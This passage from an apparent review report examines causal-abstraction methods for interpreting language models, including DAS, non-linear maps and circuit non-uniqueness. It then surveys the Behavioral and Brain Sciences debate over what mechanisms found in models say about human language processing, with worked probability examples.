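Suppose the first pair is equal and the second is not. The slots hold 1 and 0, so P is 1 and Q is 0, which is correct. We then change P to 0 and leave Q alone. Both pairs now count as unequal, so the algorithm predicts "yes". To represent P = 0 and Q = 0, the first slot must hold 0 and the second must hold a different value, 1. The circuit copies the 1 and answers "yes", as predicted.

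Every other combination also works, but only because the map computes the new answer and writes it into the slot that the output copies. The map, rather than the circuit, carries out the algorithm. A rotation could not compute the answer, because checking whether two values are the same is not a linear operation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such a map almost always exists. With unrestricted maps, any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

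- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each step of the algorithm its own place.
- The network solves the task, so its answers agree with the algorithm's.

The second condition matters most. If no two inputs share an activation, each activation contains all the information in its input, and a map can compute any variable from it. The third condition then ensures that the map can produce an activation that gives the required answer.

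### Perfect scores in untrained models

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps for Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. They used the task with Mary and John, and an algorithm whose one intermediate variable was the order of the names.

The maps achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy in models with random weights, which could not do the task. The largest model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map had nearly perfect accuracy at every checkpoint. A linear map's accuracy followed the model's performance much more closely.

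Flexible maps also removed differences between layers. In a small network trained to compare pairs, the variables for the pairs seemed harder to manipulate in the third layer than in the first two when researchers used linear maps. With a flexible map, all three layers scored almost perfectly. A claim about where a network stores a variable can therefore depend on which maps the researchers allowed.

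The experiments also show that the theorem's worst case is hard to reach. For a third algorithm, which stores the first item and does everything else in one step, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the flexible maps were not powerful enough. A map trained for the names task also failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names absent from its training.

The syntactic studies in this report looked for a single direction, so the theorem does not make their results trivial. But Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that these maps can learn part of a task themselves.

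### New words and new sentences

Even a single direction can fit its training sentences too closely. Kumon and Yanaka trained DAS on 200 sentence pairs for each construction, then tested it on 50 pairs with familiar vocabulary and 50 with entirely different vocabulary. Plain patching gave similar results on both sets, but the directions DAS learned did not generalise to the new vocabulary. Changing the learning rate or the number of training steps made little difference.

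Since patching still worked, the model must have processed the unfamiliar sentences in much the same way, so the failure was in the direction DAS had learned and not in the model's mechanism. Even with familiar vocabulary, DAS scored lower than patching when applied to the combined output of a layer's attention heads, especially in the early and middle layers. Researchers using only DAS would therefore have overestimated the role of later layers. DAS agreed better with patching when applied to individual heads.

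The unfamiliar sentences also used different templates, so the experiment does not show whether DAS failed because of the words or the sentence structure. In the fifteen-language study, the directions for number agreement still worked when "has" and "have" replaced "is" and "are", and when the whole sentence was in another language. Both tests kept nearly the same template. This suggests new templates may be the greater problem, although the two studies used different models and mostly different constructions.

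The evidence is weaker for object gaps, the construction the two studies have in common. With new answers, transfer between languages was significantly better than the random-answer control at the verb in three of the four models, but at the subject in only one. A good result for agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that DAS has found something equally general about questions.

### Features and circuits are not unique

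Sparse autoencoders aren't trained on the model's answers, so they cannot overfit to them as DAS can. But Boguraev and colleagues still chose DAS, partly because Heap and colleagues had found interpretable features in untrained models, and two other groups had found that features differ between training runs of the autoencoder.

An untrained model still gives different words different activations, which may be enough to produce a feature that responds to "the". A convincing label for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) adds that automatic methods for scoring such labels can give high scores even to random structure.

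Hanna and Mueller's interventions on circuits for garden-path sentences suggest that their features capture something the model uses. But another autoencoder might divide the same activations differently, so the 65 features in one circuit are not parts of the model in the way that attention heads are.

Circuits made of real components may not be unique either. Suppose two attention heads both carry the subject's number to the verb, and either is enough. A circuit with only the first head reproduces the model's behaviour, and so does one with only the second. If we ablate one head, the behaviour doesn't change, and we might wrongly conclude that the head plays no part in agreement. Joshi and colleagues point out that a change in behaviour after ablating a circuit shows that the circuit has an effect on the prompts tested, but not that it is the only explanation.

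For the theories in this report, it matters whether an intervention has found the only mechanism or one of several. For example, attention heads shared by questions and clefts rule out entirely separate processing, but the model may also have other heads that serve only one of the two constructions.

We also shouldn't expect a different model to use the same heads. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compared nine training runs of Pythia at each of four sizes. Heads that attend to the previous token emerged after about 1,000 steps in nearly all of the runs, but their positions varied considerably. Findings about what heads do are therefore more likely to hold in another model than findings about where they are.

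### Narrowing the search

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. Although Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose between a simple map and a more accurate one, the design of a transformer gives one reason to prefer linear maps. Attention heads compute their queries, keys and values from the residual stream by nearly linear operations, so a head can read a direction in one step. An eight-layer map may do computation that no part of the model does.

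This reason is not conclusive, because a model may store some variables in a non-linear form, as small recurrent networks do when they memorise sequences. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model, but nobody has shown that there are none.

*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Salhan and Voudouris, 2025) proposes that linguistic theory should restrict the maps further. In one example, a Turkish rule changes "n" to the sound "ng" before "g" but not before "d". If a model has a variable for this rule, switching it off should leave a plain "n" before "g", and switching it on should produce "ng" before "d". The rule forbids both results, so a search that only made correct forms more likely would not produce them.

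The advantage of this approach is that the theory determines the predicted outputs before the search begins. But it helps decide between two theories only if they predict different outputs. It could also hide a mechanism that no linguist has thought of. The study of islands used a looser search to form a new hypothesis about "and", which is a reasonable way to begin as long as that hypothesis is then tested on new data.

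Matched controls are useful whichever maps researchers allow. Besides trying arbitrary answers, researchers can run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If the search does equally well there, its success on the trained model is not evidence of what that model learned.

### What makes an explanation more than trivial

Geiger and colleagues agree with Sutter and colleagues' theorem but draw a different conclusion. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if some map lets us control the network as the algorithm predicts. They accept that the circuit with no slot for Q implements the algorithm with P and Q, because the map gives us that control. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation.

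A good explanation, in their view, also predicts what the system will do in situations we haven't yet observed. Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces match. If the child compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results, the last step is the same whatever the items are. The child should therefore also succeed with a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows, provided they can tell whether two arrows point the same way. If the child instead handles all four items in one step, as the circuit does, we have no reason to expect success with arrows, even if a clever map lets us describe the child's method in terms of P and Q.

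This is why the failure on new names counts so heavily against the flexible map. The map controlled the model on familiar names but captured nothing that would let us predict its behaviour on others. Geiger and colleagues also want explanations to help predict what a system will learn next. Few of the studies in this report have tested whether their explanations do this.

Their standard depends on what we want to explain. An engineer who needs to control one model on a fixed set of prompts may need only a narrow map. A linguist who claims that a model has a category such as "filler" needs the map to work with new words and constructions, because the category is supposed to cover them too.

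Generalisation is necessary for such a claim but not sufficient. The misleading direction in the copying network generalises perfectly, and only a comparison of pathways raises doubt about it.

### A checklist for claims about a model

These questions help to judge whether an experiment supports its claim about the inside of a model:

1. Do the rival theories predict different results for at least some of the interventions, and did the researchers state those predictions in advance?
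2. How much could the search learn by itself? Plain patching learns nothing, a single direction can learn a little, and a flexible map can learn the whole task.
3. Does the same search fail when the researchers give it arbitrary answers or an untrained model?
4. Does the intervention work with new words, new answers and new sentence templates? Success with one of these does not guarantee success with the others.
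5. Does a direction have a much larger effect than the whole component that contains it? If so, the intervention may have opened an idle pathway.
6. Does a mechanism with the same function appear in other training runs, even if it is in a different place?
7. Does the claim go beyond the intervention? An effect on the tested sentences supports "the model can use this", but "this is how the model does it" also requires evidence against other routes.

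## What a finding in a model says about people

Even if researchers show beyond reasonable doubt that a language model handles questions and clefts with one mechanism, people may still handle them with two. The experiment was on the model, so a claim about people requires a further argument.

Linguists, psychologists and philosophers argued about that further step in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Futrell and Mahowald began the exchange with an article arguing that researchers can find out a lot about how people learn and process language by studying language models, although the models do not replace linguistic theory. Many of the commentaries were sceptical. Futrell and Mahowald replied to them in April with *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026).

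### Aliens, sharks and dolphins

In the commentary *Are language models models?*, Philip Resnik imagines two aliens who are the product of billions of years of separate evolution. Within a year of landing, they have read nearly everything ever written and converse brilliantly, and they let scientists examine their brains. Resnik sees no reason to expect their brains to use the same mechanisms as ours. He thinks people who expect to find human mechanisms in language models are reasoning that anything so good at a human activity must do it the way humans do.

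The same task can be done in different ways. Sharks and dolphins hunt similar prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins listen for echoes. Resnik also gives the example of computing the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8), where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. One program starts with the first two numbers and adds upward, reaching the sixth number in four additions. Another finds the sixth number by first working out the two before it, and does the same for each of those until it gets back to the first two. If it doesn't store intermediate results, it needs seven additions. Both programs always give the right answer, so you could only distinguish them by something like their speed.

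Resnik also points out that medical researchers choose ferrets for studying influenza because they already know that ferret lungs resemble ours. The similarity between language models and people is in dispute, so Resnik would use the models as tools, for instance to estimate how predictable a word is. That use requires good predictions but no human-like mechanism.

Futrell and Mahowald answer that they would gladly study the aliens. If scientists who studied dolphins gained access to sharks with easily examined brains, they would have to ask what hunting requires, and whether sharks' and dolphins' methods are alike at some more abstract level. This is a good reason to study language models, but in giving it Futrell and Mahowald concede much of Resnik's point. Studying the sharks would show that an animal can hunt without echoes, but it would not show how dolphins hunt.

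### Equal predictions from different procedures

In *Across the levels of analysis*, Nair and Phillips recall that psychologists in the 1960s tried to predict how hard a sentence is to process from the grammatical transformations needed to derive it. That theory is now a standard cautionary tale. They see surprisal theory as a return to the same idea, with one general measure of complexity predicting one general measure of difficulty, although the measures are now much better.

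Nair and Phillips worry that a language model's good predictions may not show how people read. Predictable words are easy for the model because it computes probabilities, but they might be easy for people for another reason. Nair and Phillips cite a predictive coding model, in which each level of processing predicts the activity of the level below. This model predicts reading times for ordinary text about as well as language models of similar size do, so we cannot tell from these reading times which of the two procedures people use.

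Similarly, Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circled the Sun and the Sun circled the Earth, was as accurate as Copernicus's. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt draw a fairly optimistic lesson from such examples. A scientific model can be good without representing a mechanism. Newton's theory, for example, predicted the orbits of planets without explaining how gravity crossed empty space. Scientists can also use different models of the same thing for different purposes, such as a Newtonian model of Mercury to study its orbit and an electromagnetic one to study how it interacts with the solar wind. By this standard, a language model could be a good model of which sentences English allows and a poor one of how a reader parses them.

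Comparing a network directly with the brain does not automatically solve the problem. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine network designs with activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, while people looked at 62 images. After the researchers trained the networks and reweighted their features to fit the brain data, all nine predicted the activity well. The networks may have converged on something the brain also does, or the measure may have been too insensitive to detect their differences, in which case a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them.

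### Children learn in a different order

Language models usually learn from far more words than a child hears, and they learn in a different order. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman note that children's early vocabulary contains a disproportionate number of concrete nouns. Verbs and adjectives follow, and words like "of" and "the" come later. The early output of language models consists largely of "the", commas and full stops, which are the most frequent tokens. Children also use single words meaningfully before they combine words, whereas models produce grammatical strings well before sensible ones.

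Children can even add grammar that was not in their input. Deaf children brought together in a new school in Nicaragua created a sign language, and each new group of pupils made it more systematic. The second group, for example, began to use the position of signs in space to show that those signs referred to the same thing. Nobody knows whether a language model could do anything comparable.

People become worse at learning grammar around puberty. In one experiment, however, language models learned a second language faster because they had already learned a first. Researchers have produced a human-like decline in models only by limiting, partway through training, how much the models could change. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman take this as a sign that the human decline comes from maturation rather than from experience with language.

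A trained model and an adult speaker could still share a mechanism, since two learners can acquire the same mechanism in different ways. But the differences in how they learn remove one reason to expect this, and they matter more for theories about learning. Lidz and Howitt emphasise that infants learn which verbs take objects at about 15 or 16 months, a few months before they understand questions with displaced objects, and that we have an explanation for this order. They add that language models do not allow this kind of analysis. That is too strong, because researchers have already followed filler-gap mechanisms through training checkpoints, though the order in which a model learns may turn out to differ from the order in infants.

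### Languages that people could not learn

Chomsky argues that children learn language quickly because they are born able to consider only certain kinds of grammar. If so, there should be "impossible" languages that children could not learn in the normal way, such as one whose rules depend on counting words. A language model that learned them as easily as English would lack this restriction.

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell argue that models learn some impossible languages, such as those with partly reversed sentences, about as well as normal ones. The languages that models had real trouble learning were closer to noise. One had random word order. Another had a different arbitrary word order for every sentence length, so learning it amounted to learning many languages at once.

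Futrell and Mahowald reply that in the disputed 2024 study, which they co-wrote, every altered language was harder for the model than English. Bowers and Mitchell say that several of these languages were almost as easy, so both descriptions could be accurate. The disagreement is over whether a small difference is enough. A slight preference for real languages may show that a model shares some human biases, but it cannot explain why people would never develop the altered ones.

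People are also a complicated standard of comparison. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 experiment in which adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment for the opposite purpose, because a brain network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to the impossible rules. The adults seem to have handled the real and impossible rules by different means despite similar scores, so accuracy alone would have missed the difference in people too.

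These results bear on why human languages are the way they are. They are less relevant to whether a model that has learned English processes it as English speakers do. A learner without human restrictions could still develop a human-like mechanism for clefts, because people produced the English text it learned from.

### When a problem has few solutions

The main argument for expecting similar mechanisms in models and people is the contravariance principle, which Futrell and Mahowald take from the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins. A problem is hard here if a solution must satisfy many competing demands at once. Harder problems have fewer solutions, so two systems that solve the same hard problem are more likely to do so in the same way. There are many ways to sort a list of numbers, so two programs that sort lists may have little in common. Vision has fewer possible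 solutions because it must be fast, reliable and able to work in changing light.

Vision is the best precedent for artificial networks and brains developing similar mechanisms. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that neurons early in the visual system respond to edges. Decades later, networks trained to recognise objects developed edge detectors in their early layers without being instructed to. Their later layers resembled later stages of processing in the primate brain. Octopuses and their relatives, whose visual systems evolved separately from ours, also share some features of visual processing with primates.

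An example with invented numbers shows why the number of solutions matters. Suppose linguists can think of 20 procedures for some task, do not know which of them work, and consider people equally likely to use any of them. The chance that people use procedure M is 5%. The linguists then find M in a model, which proves that it works. If two of the 20 procedures work, and people are equally likely to use either, the chance that they use M rises to 50%. If ten work, it rises to only 10%.

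Resnik objects that language is less like vision than it seems, because it divides into distinct problems, such as recognising sounds and building sentences. This would multiply the possible solutions, since four independent problems with three solutions each can be solved in 81 ways. Futrell and Mahowald reply that psychologists have exaggerated the division, and that people process sound, grammar and meaning together. The sharks and dolphins are a better counterexample to the principle than Resnik's Fibonacci example, which doesn't count against it because the principle predicts many solutions to easy problems.

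The principle also assumes that the model and people have solved the same problem, which is doubtful for some languages. Ármannsson and colleagues tested a common pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones, while the best of the leading models from 2024 was right 57% of the time and nearly all the others did worse than chance. Even a model that masters the sentences may have solved a different problem, because it can keep thousands of earlier words available. A human reader can't do this, so a procedure that relies on it wouldn't work for people.

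We should therefore expect people and models to converge most on whatever their shared tasks require. Both must connect a filler to a distant gap, for example, and any mechanism that does this may need certain properties. The task need not determine how long the filler stays in memory or what happens after a misreading.

### Patterns that are real at a higher level

Futrell and Mahowald's second reply does not require the mechanisms to match. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined aliens who could predict everything people do from the physics of their atoms. They could predict that a clump of atoms would move towards a coffee shop, but without the idea that a person wants coffee, they would miss an easier way to predict it. Dennett calls beliefs and desires real patterns because they let us describe and predict behaviour far more simply than the physics does.

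In the same way, "grammatical subject" could be a real pattern even if nothing in a brain or a network corresponds to it neatly. The concept lets us state a short rule that predicts which verb form will follow in millions of sentences. If the pattern is real, linguists would have no reason to abandon the concept just because a network's internal workings are messy.

In the preprint of their article, Futrell and Mahowald apply the idea to competence, the knowledge of language that linguists distinguish from its imperfect use. Some linguists say that people have error-free competence even though they make mistakes, and that networks have no such competence. Futrell and Mahowald answer that we never observe competence in people but infer it because it explains what they say and accept, and that we can do the same for a network.

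Nefdt and Ladyman ask whether these patterns are in the sentences people produce or in the minds that produce them. They also wonder whether the exact rules of grammar lie underneath the messy behaviour rather than above it, as in the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells in which a few exact rules produce complicated moving shapes. Futrell and Mahowald think beliefs are a better comparison. We all believe that the moon is not made of cheese, although most of us have never thought about it and probably nothing in our heads consistently corresponds to that belief.

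Their answer protects linguistic theory, but it makes findings in models less informative about the mind. If "subject" is a pattern in English, any system that learns English well should show some trace of it. We would then expect to find it in a model however people process sentences, so finding it does little to help us choose between theories of human sentence processing.

### Procedures and formal theories

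In *Keeping it real*, Millière thinks that real patterns are too modest a goal, because many stable statistical regularities would count as real patterns, whereas a linguistic theory often proposes a particular sequence of steps. Researchers can use causal abstraction to test whether a model goes through those steps. Millière expects either result to be useful. If a model converges on a procedure that linguists had proposed, that is evidence that the procedure is a robust solution to a hard problem. If it uses a different procedure, linguists may have to reconsider what people do.

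Futrell and Mahowald share the enthusiasm but expect less tidy answers, because the computations in both networks and brains are spread over many parts and are often only approximate. The cases so far mostly support this expectation, with mechanisms that transfer partly and variables that are only partly abstract. This makes comparing models with people harder, since a theory would have to predict which of these imperfections people share.

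Describing the inside of a network in psychological terms makes it possible to compare the network with a theory of the mind, though the comparison may fail. This is an advance on the older debate, in which both sides often assumed that no such description was possible. *How Can Deep Neural Networks Inform Theory in Psychological Science?* (McGrath et al., 2024) describes enthusiasts who concluded that networks had made psychological theories obsolete, and sceptics who concluded that networks were irrelevant to psychology. The article also reviews work that has produced such descriptions.

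Futrell and Mahowald see the success of language models as support for usage-based theories, in which grammar emerges from experience with language, but McCoy's commentary points out that networks can also embody the formal theories of Chomsky's tradition. McCoy and colleagues trained a network on many artificial languages that all fit a formal theory of syllables. It could then learn the syllable patterns of a new language from 100 examples, while a standard network needed 20,000. It could also learn languages that the theory rules out, but only with much more data, so the theory's absolute ban had become a strong preference in the network.

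Existing language models may have acquired such preferences too, for example from computer code. Futrell and Mahowald agree this is possible and say it would be a striking victory for the formal tradition. They still think models already support the other side, because the models descend from statistical approaches that many linguists thought could never handle grammar. This is a fair point about what those linguists predicted, but we can find out what a successful model has learned only by looking inside it.

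### Four inferences from a model to people

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different inferences as one. Futrell and Mahowald give a thought experiment about c-command, a relation between positions in a sentence's structure that helps explain why "himself" in "The boy's father hurt himself" means the father and not the boy. Suppose a single neuron in a language model were positive whenever one word c-commanded another and negative otherwise. They would conclude that c-command is useful for processing English, that a system can learn it with little built-in grammar, and that we have an idea of how neurons could represent it. They do not conclude that people have such a neuron, which is a separate inference that needs a stronger premise.

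| Inference | Extra premise |
|---|---|
| Something thought necessary for an ability is not necessary | The claim covers systems like the model, and the model really has the ability and lacks the thing |
| A mechanism is enough for an ability | The mechanism does the work in the model and, if the claim is about people, they have what it depends on |
| A hypothesis about people is worth testing | The hypothesis predicts something we can measure in people |
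| People have the mechanism | The model would have been less likely to have it if people did not |

Many researchers thought that children needed abstract rules and categories to learn grammar. Ambridge regards language models as proof that a learner can do without them. Models start without built-in grammatical categories, but they seem to develop something like variables and grammatical roles during training, so it is less clear that they do without learned ones. And if the original claim was about what a child can learn from a child's experience, a model trained on most of the internet is not a counterexample.

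McCoy's syllable network is an example of the second. The researchers knew which bias they had given it and compared it with a network without that bias, so they could attribute the faster learning to the bias. A mechanism found inside a large language model is harder to isolate, because it may depend on everything else the model has learned. Even a complete demonstration that a bias speeds up learning would not show that children have it, since another bias might work just as well.

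The third inference depends least on the model. The conjecture that English has two kinds of "and" would be worth testing in a priming experiment wherever it came from, but the test requires a statement of what people should do if the conjecture is true. Kallini and Potts call such statements linking hypotheses and regard finding informative ones as the real difficulty. For example, researchers might limit how much earlier text a model can use and propose that this limit corresponds to human memory. They could then predict which sentences should become harder as the limit tightens, and check whether people with poorer memories struggle with the same ones.

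Only the fourth inference makes the finding in the model evidence that people have the mechanism, and its premise is about probabilities.

### How much a finding should change our minds

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose we think there is a 0.50 chance that people have mechanism M. If they do, we think there is a 0.9 chance that a language model has it too. If they don't, we think the chance is still 0.7, because M is a good way to predict text.

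Imagine 200 disputes like this one. In 100 of them people have M, and the model has it in 90 of those. In the other 100 people lack M, but the model has it in 70. Altogether the model has M in 160 cases, and in 90 of them people have it too. As a formula,

P(people have M, given that the model has it) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 0.56

So a perfectly reliable finding raises the probability from 0.50 to only about 0.56. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of the 0.9 to the 0.7. If both were 0.9, the finding would not change the probability. The apparent parallel readings of garden-path sentences are probably close to this case, since a transformer would be likely to have them either way.

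With the same numbers, learning that the model lacks M would be more informative. The model lacks M in 10 of the 100 cases in which people have it and 30 of the 100 in which they don't, so the probability that people have M would fall to 0.25. In practice, though, researchers learn only that they haven't found M. If their search misses M in 40% of the models that have it, they will fail to find it in 46 of the first 100 cases and 58 of the second, and the probability will fall only to about 0.44.

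Finding M in more models may not help much either. If ten models were independent pieces of evidence, finding M in all of them would raise the probability to about 0.93. But most language models are transformers that learned to predict similar text. If those similarities alone determined whether they had M, either all ten would have it or none would, and the probability would stay at 0.56.

### Evidence that would widen the gap

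The most direct way to make the finding more informative is to reduce the 0.7 by looking for mechanisms that a model would be unlikely to have unless people had them too. Researchers could vary their models' training data, memory and design, and see which versions make the same kinds of mistakes as people and learn things in a similar order. If M appeared in those versions but not in others that predicted text equally well, it would be harder to dismiss as a by-product of prediction. If this reduced the 0.7 to 0.2 and left the 0.9 unchanged, the same starting probability of 0.50 would rise to about 0.82.

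This means treating each model as one hypothesis among several, an approach that Golan and colleagues (2023) defend for vision in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*. Networks perform the task and make predictions for any image, so researchers can find where a network fails and build a better one. Comparing networks with people is most useful on inputs where the networks disagree.

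For questions and clefts, the comparison should include constructions that look less alike. Lidz and Howitt object that the evidence for shared filler-gap mechanisms depends on constructions that are very similar on the surface. They would also want to see comparatives and sentences like "Syntax is easy for engineers to ignore", where "syntax" is understood as the object of "ignore". If a direction learned from questions also worked in those constructions, and failed in sentences that people reject, similar wording would no longer explain the transfer.

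The other source of evidence is people. Reading times, priming, errors and brain recordings can distinguish procedures that produce the same sentences, just as running times can distinguish the two Fibonacci programs. Suppose M predicts a priming effect, which we would see with probability 0.8 if people have M and 0.2 if they don't. Observing the effect would raise the probability that people have M from 0.50 to 0.80, or from the 0.56 we reached using the model to about 0.84. Most of the change comes from the experiment on people, although researchers might never have thought to run it without the model.
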